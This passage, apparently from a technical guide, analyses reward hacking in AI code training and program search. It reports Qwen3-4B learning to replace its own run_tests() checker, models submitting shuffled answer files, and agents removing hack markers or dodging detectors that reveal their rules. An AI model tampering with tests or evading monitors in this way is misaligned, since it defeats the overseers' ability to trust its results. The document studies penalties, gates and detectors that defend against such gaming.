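In 2025, researchers compared these two signals on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and tested it on 113 others. In each prompt, they told the model that a function called `run_tests()` would check its answer, but not that if it wrote its own `run_tests()`, that version would replace the real one.

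An answer counted as a hack if it passed the model's version of the tests but failed the real ones. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. Without any intervention, hacking became the dominant behaviour in every run within about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. The trained models then hacked in 79 per cent of their answers to the test problems, even though the researchers had varied the function's name to rule out simple memorisation. In another 14 per cent, the models solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. Some replacement functions contained only the word `return`, and others printed the results without checking them.

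A correct answer earned 3.5 points, 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for using the right format. A successful hack earned the same 3.5, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5. The researchers tried two ways of using a detector:

- The *penalty* subtracted 3 points from every answer the detector flagged.
- *Screening* dropped flagged answers from the batch, so that they had no influence on the weights.

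The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model answer each problem 16 times and compares each reward with the average for that problem. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose that of 16 answers, 4 are correct, 8 are wrong and 4 are hacks, and the detector is perfect. The table shows how far each kind of answer lies from the average. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't affect the signs.)

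| Answers | No detector | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2 |
| 8 wrong | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 4 hacks | +1.5 | −0.75 | no effect |

Without a detector, training reinforces hacking as strongly as it reinforces solving the problem. The penalty trains the model away from hacking, while screening only stops hacking from being reinforced. But when none of the model's answers to a problem are correct, this penalty gives caught hacks and honest failures the same 0.5 points, so the model learns nothing from either.

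### Penalties prevented more hacking, and screening cost less skill

The researchers ran each combination of detector and response with three random seeds. With their perfect detector, which used the real tests, the penalty kept hacking at about 0 per cent and screening kept it at 0.9 per cent. Both sets of models also solved more test problems than models trained without the loophole, which the researchers hadn't expected and couldn't fully explain.

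Some hacking survived screening even though the detector never missed a hack, probably because some correct answers also replaced the tests. The detector didn't treat these as hacks, so they kept their full reward, and the model's habit of writing a `run_tests()` function grew. Sometimes the model then wrote one alongside a wrong solution. Penalising those cases probably discouraged the habit itself.

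A perfect detector is rarely available, so the researchers also tried four weaker ones. Two were versions of the perfect detector with 10 or 30 per cent of its verdicts reversed. The third was a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and was right about 80 per cent of the time during training. The fourth was a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right only about half the time. It caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of the hacks, however, so most of its mistakes were false positives.

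With the probe, hacking took over in one of the three screening runs and in none of the penalty runs. With the judge, hacking took over in two of the three screening runs, while the penalty still gave some protection. The penalty did worst with the detector that was right 90 per cent of the time. The model learned to hack in one of those three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15 per cent. The penalty worked better with the probe, even though the probe was less accurate, perhaps because it also detected early signs of hacking.

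Screening and the penalty were each tested with five detectors and three seeds per detector. The hacking rate ended above 20 per cent in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. This only weakly favours the penalty, because if those five runs had fallen at random among all 30, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the programming test problems than models trained with a penalty (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). When the detector wrongly flags an honest answer, screening only discards that answer, while a penalty trains the model to avoid whatever the answer contained, including good code.

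### The penalty that makes hacking unprofitable

In the penalty run that went wrong, the detector still caught about nine in ten hacks. Around step 50, a few hacks went undetected and earned full reward. By about step 100, hacks made up a fifth of all answers.

The arithmetic shows why catching most of them wasn't enough. A caught hack kept its 0.5 points for format, and a missed one earned 3.5. On average a hack earned

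0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

while an honest wrong answer earned 0.5. On a problem the model couldn't solve, hacking was the better bet.

The general condition follows from the same sum. Let *H* be the reward for a hack that the detector misses, *F* the reward for an honest failure, *d* the detection rate and *P* the penalty. Every hack starts with H and loses P with probability d, so its average reward is H − dP. Hacking pays less than honest failure when H − dP is below F, which means

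P > (H − F) ÷ d

Here H is 3.5, F is 0.5 and d is 0.9, so the penalty has to exceed 3 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.33. The researchers used 3. They calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1. The penalty would have to exceed about 4.3 if the detection rate were 70 per cent, and 6 if it were 50 per cent.

By this condition, a penalty of 3 is too small for any imperfect detector, yet most of the penalty runs stayed clean. GRPO compares a hack's reward with the average reward for answers to the same problem, and correct answers raise that average. If hacks are still rare, a reward of 0.8 falls below the average once more than a tenth of the answers are correct. Qwen3-4B could already solve about a fifth of the training problems at the start, so on many of them GRPO discouraged hacking even with this small a penalty. A penalty that meets the condition also discourages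 hacking on problems where the model has no correct answers to learn from.

In training, a single set of weights produces all the hacks, so penalising nine of them makes a missed tenth less likely too, unlike in a search that keeps only its top scorers, where a missed hack wins however heavily the scorer penalises the others. The penalty must still scale with the reward. If a missed timer hack scores 1,000 and a failed attempt at improvement scores 1, a detector that catches 90 per cent of hacks needs to subtract more than 1,110 from each one it catches to make hacking score worse on average than failing.

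Screening has no equivalent condition. The hacks that remain in the batch are the ones the detector missed, and each keeps its full 3.5 points. A better detector leaves fewer of them, but any that remain always train the model to hack.

### When screening removes too much

False positives can make screening fail even when the detector catches most hacks. Suppose a batch holds 200 honest answers and 50 hacks, and the detector catches 45 of the hacks. If it flags no honest answers, the 5 missed hacks make up 2.4 per cent of the remaining batch. If it also flags 120 honest answers, the same 5 hacks make up 5.9 per cent and have more than twice the influence on the weights. The model then writes more hacks in the next batch.

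In one run with the probe, an example of what the researchers call *over-screening*, the detector's accuracy fell and it began to remove more than half of each batch. Correct answers were already scarce, so the hacks it missed had few other high-reward samples to compete with and eventually made up most of what the model was learning from. Training against a detector can weaken it, because the model may come to favour hacks that the detector misses.

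A designer can watch for over-screening by recording the share of each batch that the detector removes. If that share climbs while a sample checked by hand shows no increase in hacking, the detector is getting worse.

### From screening to a gate

In this experiment, the researchers screened answers after running the code. The perfect detector needed the results of the real tests, so it couldn't have screened them earlier. Dropping an answer before or after running it should have the same effect on the weights, provided the detector gives the same verdict. But the experiment can't show how well a detector that sees only the source code would have done, or what damage a gate that rejected code before it ran would have prevented.

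The experiment also used a model that is tiny by current standards (4 billion parameters, or weights), with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and there was only one main loophole. A larger model might find the loophole sooner or respond differently to the penalty. The model trained on separate problems and no answer became the parent of another, so the experiment leaves out the main way a hack spreads in a code search.

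### Rejecting the code and penalising the model

A system can refuse to run a candidate and still give the proposer a low score for it, as *Frontis-MA1* does with its fixed reward of −0.5. Early versions of the model it trains, especially the smaller ones, got stuck at very low rewards on difficult tasks. The researchers looked at individual cases and found that the model often shuffled the sample answer file supplied with a task and submitted it.

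The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini judge each program. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a program flagged as a hack gets less than 0, so it does worse than an honest program that scores 0. The shuffled file uses no machine time, but training still discourages it.

If the training worked on simple averages, a penalty of −0.5 would deter hacking even if the judge were only moderately reliable. Even if a missed hack earned the maximum reward of 1, hacking would earn a lower average reward than honest failure as long as the judge caught more than two-thirds of hacks. A shuffled file usually scores far less than 1, so the penalty would still work if the judge caught a smaller share.

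But *Frontis-MA1* uses a formula that gives extra weight to the best program in each group. No program can receive a push below −1, however low its reward, but a program that beats 15 others that tie receives a push of about +13. If that program is a hack the judge missed, its push can outweigh the negative pushes on several hacks the judge caught. The condition based on averages therefore doesn't apply to this kind of training.

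*Frontis-MA1* doesn't report the judge's accuracy or compare the −0.5 penalty with discarding the flagged programs. It is evidence that the combination is practical, but not that the combination works better than either response alone.

### What a fixed proposer can learn from an explanation

A fixed proposer can learn only from its prompt, and it can learn very little from a bare number there. It can't tell from a score of −1e12 whether the candidate tampered with the clock or left out a bracket. It could tell from an explanation, which can be included with a rejection as easily as with a penalty.

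Google's documentation for AlphaEvolve consistently recommends telling the language model that proposes code why a candidate failed. In a beginner's tutorial on packing circles into a square, Google gives any candidate with overlapping circles a score of minus infinity and a note on what went wrong. The candidate is left out of the ranking, but the note goes back to Gemini, the model that writes the next candidates. Google Cloud also recommends including details of the failure in later prompts when code fails validation and never runs.

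Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* recommends feedback that is specific, actionable and concise, and gives "evaluation failed" as an example of a poor message. It also advises customers to shorten long error traces, because their contents may trigger a safety filter that drops the output without warning.

For rule violations, a very specific message may help the proposer evade the detector. If the gate reports that it found `setattr` on line 12, the proposer may learn to avoid `setattr` and change the clock with a plain assignment. A message saying that programs may not alter the clock states the rule without describing the detector. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports more hacking when the agent could read the functions that checked for it, which is a reason to prefer the second message.

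#### Whether models act on the failures they see

An explanation helps only if the model uses it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this on the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. That system often picks one of an agent's failed tasks at random and asks for an improvement to the agent based on that failure. If the failure guides the change, the new agent should succeed on that task more often than on the other tasks its parent failed.

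Across 145 changes, the new agents were no better at the failed task that prompted the change than at their parents' other failed tasks. They solved the first 8.3 per cent of the time and the others 11.6 per cent of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. By the study's calculation, the test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points. One possible reason for the result is that the model that writes the code doesn't see the failure. It works from a deliberately general proposal, written by another model that has read the record of the failed task.

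The Darwin Gödel Machine may have improved without its proposer learning. In a simulation of its main run, changes had an average effect of zero, so any progress came from choosing the better agents as parents. The best simulated score had a median of 0.51, and the real run reached 0.50. This doesn't prove that the real proposer learned nothing, but it shows that a search can make this much progress without such learning. In a search like that, a penalty would work almost entirely by affecting which agents are chosen as parents.

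Direct feedback did better in a controlled experiment. Small models saw a question they had got wrong, along with the correct answer, and then revised their own instructions. Qwen3-4B was 20 percentage points more likely to fix a question if it had seen that question than if it had seen another failure of the same kind. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the advantage was 7 points and not statistically significant.

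Fixing the failure could also do more harm than good. In an earlier experiment, Qwen3-4B's revisions corrected 28 per cent of its wrong answers but broke 31 per cent of its correct ones. It had far more correct answers than wrong ones, so its score fell by 19 points. The worst losses came when the model rewrote the line that set the length and format of its answers. In the next experiment, He prevented the model from changing that line, and the losses were much smaller.

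These experiments tested ordinary task failures, not rule violations. A violation may be easier to correct, because the message can name the rule and the fix is often to delete a line. But one of He's tests shows how a model can misread a rejection. The instructions contained a planted error, a rule to write counts as words, so the model answered "five" where the marking required "5". In half of the 12 cases, the model concluded that it had broken the rule, although it had followed the rule exactly. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the bad rule more firmly.

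### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a gate with a penalty inside a program search using the same detector for both. The Qwen3-4B experiment compares similar responses, but during training. *Harmony Harness* tested acceptance rules inside a program search, but it compared ways of trading security against function, not responses to tampering.

A direct test would also have to separate the effect of the score from the effect of any explanation. If the proposer were given an explanation for penalised candidates but not for rejected ones, the penalty could look better only because the proposer had been told what it did wrong. The experimenter could independently vary whether flagged candidates run and whether the proposer is given an explanation. Counting the new hacks the proposer writes afterwards, as well as those that get through, would show whether it had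 learned anything.

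## What rejecting harmless changes costs

A stricter detector usually flags more harmless code along with the hacks. If flagged code is rejected before it runs, nobody finds out what it would have scored. With a penalty, the measured score is still recorded, so the designer can later look for flagged candidates that did well. But a penalty may harm the search just as much, because one large enough to put every flagged hack below every honest program does the same to harmless programs flagged by mistake.

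Refactors are especially easy to flag by mistake. A refactor reorganises code without changing what the program does, so it can touch many lines, names and files and still be harmless.

### Four harmless edits that simple rules reject

This example reuses the sorting search and the gate described earlier, and assumes the tests import the sorting function by its name, `sort_list`. None of the edits in this table changes how the program behaves.

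| Harmless edit | Rule that rejects it | More precise rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a helper function out of the editable region | Code outside the region must match the original | All the original code must still be there, in order; a new function needs an unused name and must pass the checks for editable code |
| Renaming `sort_list` and keeping the old name as an alias | The file must define a function called `sort_list` | The name `sort_list` must lead to a function in the editable region |
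| Choosing a method with `getattr(self, "sort_" + kind)` | No use of `getattr` | Allow `getattr` on the candidate's own objects if the name begins with fixed text such as `sort_` |
| Reformatting the scorer's file | The file's hash must match | The syntax tree must match, including strings |

The precise rule for helpers still rejects moving a protected helper into the editable region, because later candidates could then rewrite it. The rule also has to check any function that moves out of that region, because Python evaluates a function's default arguments when it loads the file, and those arguments could contain a hack.

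Starting the name with fixed text removes most of the danger of `getattr`, since no name beginning with `sort_` can be `perf_counter` or `__globals__`. The proposer could also avoid `getattr` by listing the methods in a dictionary, so banning `getattr` does little harm if the proposer is told about the ban.

For the reformatted file, the system could skip the comparison and restore the original before scoring. If the proposer renames `sort_list` and forgets the alias, the system could add one. Both repairs avoid rejecting the candidate, but someone has to write and test them.

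### Most rejections can be mistakes

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, 20 of them unsafe. The gate's detector flags 95 per cent of unsafe candidates and 5 per cent of harmless ones. The gate rejects 19 of the 20 unsafe candidates and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so 49 of its 68 rejections, or 72 per cent, are mistakes.

The share depends heavily on how common hacks are. The last row of the table uses 13 per cent, the proportion of attempts that researchers excluded in one of the GPU experiments described earlier.

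| Unsafe candidates per 1,000 | False-positive rate | Unsafe rejected | Harmless rejected | Rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 20 | 1% | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| 130 | 5% | 124 | 44 | 26% |

A 5 per cent false-positive rate is realistic. GPT-5's rate was 4.6 per cent when it judged METR's more complex tasks. If 20 in 1,000 candidates were unsafe, 73 per cent of GPT-5's rejections on those tasks would be mistakes, compared with 37 per cent at its false-positive rate on short contest programs.

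The gate in the example is still a reasonable one, because it cuts the unsafe share of the candidates from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent and rejects only one harmless candidate in 20. But 72 per cent of the candidates it rejects are harmless, which matters to anyone who acts on the rejections. A person reviewing the rejected code would find nothing wrong with most of it, and a proposer that reads the gate's messages would mostly learn to avoid harmless code.

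### Ten harmless steps in a row

A good program usually results from several changes, each of which has to pass. If each harmless change has a 95 per cent chance of passing, the chance that ten in a row pass is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

| Harmless steps | 1% false positives | 5% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 81% | 52% |
| 6 | 94% | 74% | 38% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 20% |

Ten steps may be too many for a short search. In EvoTrace, the collection of runs that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed, each run lasted 100 iterations. The median line of descent from the starting program to the final best one was six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the competitive programming tasks. Most candidates were on branches that contributed nothing to the final best program, so most false positives would have been on those branches too.

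The calculation also allows only one attempt per step. A search can draw the same parent again, and with two independent attempts at every step, the chance of completing ten steps rises to about 97.5 per cent.

It is less clear whether another attempt would be as good. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run had found a new best program, and gave a language model each original prompt ten more times. The programs it returned almost always ran but almost never matched the original. Across the 36 cases, the median replay scored 0.76 times as much as the original. The researchers conclude that the gain in score is broadly reproducible, but the ratio compares total scores, not gains. If the parent program scores 0.9 and the new best program scores 1, a replay that scores 0.76 is worse than the parent. The researchers even classify one example with a ratio of 0.96 as a reversion to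 the parent.

#### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that false positives are independent, but a gate with fixed rules gives the same code the same result every time. If the rules forbid `getattr`, a design that needs it fails on every attempt.

When false positives are correlated, a typical run is less likely to encounter one, but some kinds of program are closed off completely. Suppose that 5 per cent of designs contain something harmless that the gate always rejects, and the other 95 per cent never trigger it. A ten-step line of descent that stays with one design then has a 95 per cent chance of getting through, compared with about 60 per cent if each step had an independent 5 per cent chance of rejection. But the search can never reach the designs that the gate rejects.

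### MetaShare's limits on files and lines

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MetaShare*, describe a gate made entirely of simple rules. Their system evolves an AI agent by rewriting the software around its language model. In each generation, up to three copies of a proposer write a patch (a set of edits) to the same parent. A patch must satisfy four conditions:

- It changes at least one of two allowed files, `task_agent.py` and `meta_agent.py`.
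- It applies cleanly to the parent's code.
- The allowed files still compile afterwards.
- It adds and removes between 5 and 300 lines in those files, counted together.

The system multiplies four results of 0 or 1, so a single failure rejects the whole patch. If several patches pass, it picks one at random, and if none pass, that generation has no child.

The lower limit excludes many small fixes. Replacing one line counts as two changes, one removed and one added, so even a patch that replaces two lines is too small. The limit would reject a patch restoring the five characters missing from the CacheCraft program, as well as an example edit in EvoTrace that improved the score by changing a single number.

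Moving a 151-line function within a file counts as 302 changes, which exceeds the limit. Moving it to a new file counts as only 151, because the gate ignores lines outside the two allowed files. The limit therefore makes it easier to move code out of the files the gate checks than to reorganise it within them.

Bhutani and colleagues acknowledge this gap and warn that the gate is "not a containment boundary". A patch that changes an allowed file can also add new files of any length, which the gate neither compiles nor counts.

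In one run, the same gap let in a valuable change. The first 19 recorded changes had all left the score at zero. Then all three proposers wrote patches that created new files, two to choose between language models and one to break tasks into parts. The gate passed all three and picked one that switched the agent to a different model, and the score on the development tasks rose from 0 to 0.5. A strict rule against touching other files would have rejected every patch in that generation. Writing three patches protects well against random false positives, since at a 5 per cent rate all three would be rejected only about once in 8,000 generations, but it protects little when all three break the same rule.

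The proposers' basic instruction is to modify any part of the codebase, with no mention of the limits. Bhutani and colleagues log each check's result but don't report how many patches the gate rejected, and they didn't test other size limits. Their results therefore can't show whether the gate helped or hindered the search.

### Which kinds of edit produce the gains

A false positive does more harm if it removes the kind of edit that improves programs. EvoTrace sorts edits into nine types, and an edit can belong to several. For each type, Pelleriti and colleagues report an odds ratio, which is the odds that an edit of that type raised the score divided by the odds for other edits. The ratio was 3.58 for edits that added or removed an outside library, 1.61 for efficiency improvements and 1.55 for architectural changes, which replace a core part of the algorithm. If 20 per cent of other edits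 raised the score, a ratio of 3.58 would mean that about 47 per cent of library edits did.

By this measure, a ban on imports removes the most productive type of edit. But the figure comes from only 104 edits, and this was the only category where the language model's labels did not closely match a human's. The main example is also misleading. An edit that imported two numerical libraries raised the score by 0.991, but the code it replaced appears to have been little more than a placeholder comment, so almost any working program would have done better.

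The case for protecting architectural changes is weaker than the odds ratio suggests. In the ancestry of each run's best program, efficiency edits were 1.42 times as common as among all edits, number tuning 1.27 times and added components 1.21 times. Pelleriti and colleagues don't list architectural changes as over-represented in that ancestry or among the edits that set a new best score.

However, lost tuning is easier to replace. The researchers took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted the constants in each one with Bayesian optimisation, an automatic method for choosing numbers, which needed only 24 runs of the scorer. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. If a gate wrongly rejects changes to constants, the designer can therefore redo that work at the end with few scorer runs, but tuning can't recover a new algorithm that the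 gate rejected.

Pure refactors are harder to value because, by definition, they shouldn't change the score. Their benefit comes later, when the tidier program makes another improvement possible, so a count of immediate gains misses it. EvoTrace's example of a refactor did raise the score by 9,248 points, although it only moved a type definition above the code that used it. The task was in C++, which generally requires a type to be defined before use, so the parent program probably didn't compile. A gate that treated the edit as pointless reshuffling would have rejected the repair.

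### Rejection rates without error rates

We can infer little about false positives from a high rejection rate. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that edits its own source code and then runs on the edited version. The system first runs fixed checks on things such as version numbers and file sizes. It then takes a fingerprint of the proposed edit, and a panel of language models reviews the edit and can block it. The system takes a second fingerprint to confirm that nothing changed during the review.

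By August 2026, one publicly deployed agent had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself, and the review panel's recent block rate was 63.5 per cent. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't say how many of the blocked edits were harmful or what period "recent" covers. If the rate applied to all 1,522 attempts, the panel would have approved about 556, but the agent made 1,085 commits (saved changes) to its own code. The rate therefore can't describe the whole period unless many edits skipped review.

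The agent can also revise a blocked edit and resubmit it, so the number of blocks doesn't equal the number of lost ideas. The reviewers may be blocking buggy code as well as dangerous code. They could also approve unsafe edits, and Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that language-model reviewers can share the agent's blind spots.

Even a careful count of false positives would depend on what the designer forbids. MetaShare allowed its agent to switch to another language model, so rejecting a patch that made the switch would have been a false positive. Ouroboros treats such a switch as a security matter because the new model may be more capable, refuse different requests or cost far more.

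*MetaShare* includes one small count of false positives, from a filter on prose. A language model suggests new kinds of change to the proposers without knowing which tasks the agent is solving, and the filter stops its suggestions from revealing those tasks. Bhutani and colleagues checked all 34 sets of suggestions against a strict list that included 60 task names and got two matches, "counter" and "accumulate", both ordinary words that are also names of exercises. The filter they actually use blocks only distinctive task names, those with a hyphen or at least 12 characters, and it flagged none of the suggestions.

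*EvilGenie*'s rates for honest programs are the closest measurements for code, but those programs were complete solutions to separate problems. A refactor inside a long search might be easier to judge, because the reviewer can compare it with its parent, or harder, because it touches more code.

### Judging a change by its permissions

In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) study agents that replace their own software while holding permissions, such as a right to spend money. A ledger outside the agent controls whether a new version may inherit those permissions. Zhu and Wang measure what they call safe-successor retention, the share of harmless new versions that a rule allows to take over from the old one.

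Their test has 32 cases, 14 harmless and 18 unsafe. Six of the harmless cases are refactors, each changing a different part of the agent, such as its code, choice of model or memory policy. Six more remove some of its permissions. The other two are an ordinary replacement and a new grant of permissions from an independent source.

| Rule | Correct decisions | Harmless cases kept |
|---|---|---|
| Allow whatever is already running to continue | 14 of 32 | 14 of 14 |
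| Require an exact match with the old version | 18 of 32 | 0 of 14 |
| Full protocol | 32 of 32 | 14 of 14 |

The exact-match rule makes more correct decisions than the permissive one only because most of the cases are unsafe. If 20 candidates in 1,000 were unsafe, the exact-match rule would be right 20 times and the permissive rule 980 times. Evaluations have to report retention separately, because a gate that rejects everything can score well on a test made up mostly of violations.

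The full protocol keeps refactors because acceptance depends on what the new version is permitted to do, not on how much of its code has changed. A refactor passes if it requests no new permissions and leaves the controls in place. In the sorting search, a similar rule would check whether a candidate needs access to any file, module or outside function that its parent didn't use.

But the test doesn't show that a detector can recognise a harmless refactor. Zhu and Wang supply the change's effect with each case, so the ledger only has to apply the rule correctly. Fourteen cases would also be too few to establish a low error rate. Even if they were a random sample, a gate that wrongly rejected 19 per cent of harmless changes would still pass all 14 about one time in 20.

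### Reducing false positives, and what it costs

Comparing syntax trees instead of text is the improvement that takes the least machine time, almost none. It doesn't help with a renamed function or a moved helper, because those change the tree. The gate can replace each local name with a standard label before comparing, but it must keep imported names unchanged, or a call to the clock could look the same as a call to something else.

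Another option is to tell the proposer which rule it broke and let it try again. If the second attempt is independent of the first, the chance of losing a harmless change falls from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. But the proposer also gets a second attempt after an unsafe change is rejected. With 20 unsafe candidates and 95 per cent detection, the expected number that get through rises from 1 to almost 2, assuming the proposer keeps trying to cheat.

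The designer can also send doubtful cases to a second check. A candidate that edits the scorer's logic should fail at once, but one that calls `getattr` could be run on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. Running all 68 rejected candidates from the base-rate example would take about 11 hours at ten minutes each, no longer than scoring them without a gate. If the second check cleared 90 per cent of the harmless candidates and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones, it would recover about 44 of the 49 harmless candidates and let in about two more hacks.

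People could do the second check instead, but their time costs more than machine time. At 15 minutes each, 68 reviews would take 17 hours, and 49 of them would end with approval. A reviewer who has approved a long run of harmless refactors may well approve an unsafe edit that looks like one, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's removal of its markers.

A designer can estimate how often a gate wrongly rejects changes by testing it on refactors known to be harmless. They could take programs from earlier runs, rename variables, extract helpers, reorder definitions and reformat files, then confirm that each new version gives the same outputs as the old one. If the gate passes all 60 randomly chosen examples, its false-positive rate on changes of that kind is probably below 5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 examples. EvoTrace could supply realistic ones, since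 it contains the full source of more than 10,000 edits with their types, but the designer would have to check that the edits labelled as refactors preserve behaviour.

Tests prepared in advance can miss harmless changes that a rule wrongly rejects during a particular search, so the designer can also run a random sample of rejected candidates in isolation while the search continues. Ten runs would take less than two hours and would reveal a rule that was rejecting mostly good code.

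### One lost candidate against a lost population

Supporters of strict gates reply that missing a hack does far more harm than rejecting a harmless change, because the search can replace a lost candidate, while a missed hack can take over the population.

Suppose making the detector stricter raises its detection rate from 95 to 99 per cent and its false-positive rate from 5 to 15 per cent. Among 1,000 candidates, 20 of them unsafe, the stricter setting rejects on average 0.8 more unsafe candidates and 98 more harmless ones, or about 120 harmless candidates for each extra unsafe one.

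Under Ishibashi and colleagues' settings, a hack that reached the top of one of five equal pools halfway through the run would be the direct parent of about 70 later candidates. If the hack stayed in that pool, the stricter setting would lose more candidates than it saved. If the system copied the hack into all five pools, it could be the parent of about 350, and the stricter setting would save more than it lost.

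The reply fails when the mistakes are systematic. A rule that always rejects new files removes every program that needs one, along with all of that program's possible descendants. The reply also fails when good candidates are rare and hard to produce. A week-long run like CacheCraft's might produce its best idea only once. At a 15 per cent false-positive rate, six harmless steps have a 38 per cent chance of all passing on the first attempt.

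If the designer hardens the scorer so that the timer hack scores no higher than the baseline, missing the hack hurts the search only about as much as rejecting one harmless candidate. The designer can then loosen the gate's rules about clocks and remove any leftover tampering from the winning program by hand, but the rule against banned libraries has to stay strict.
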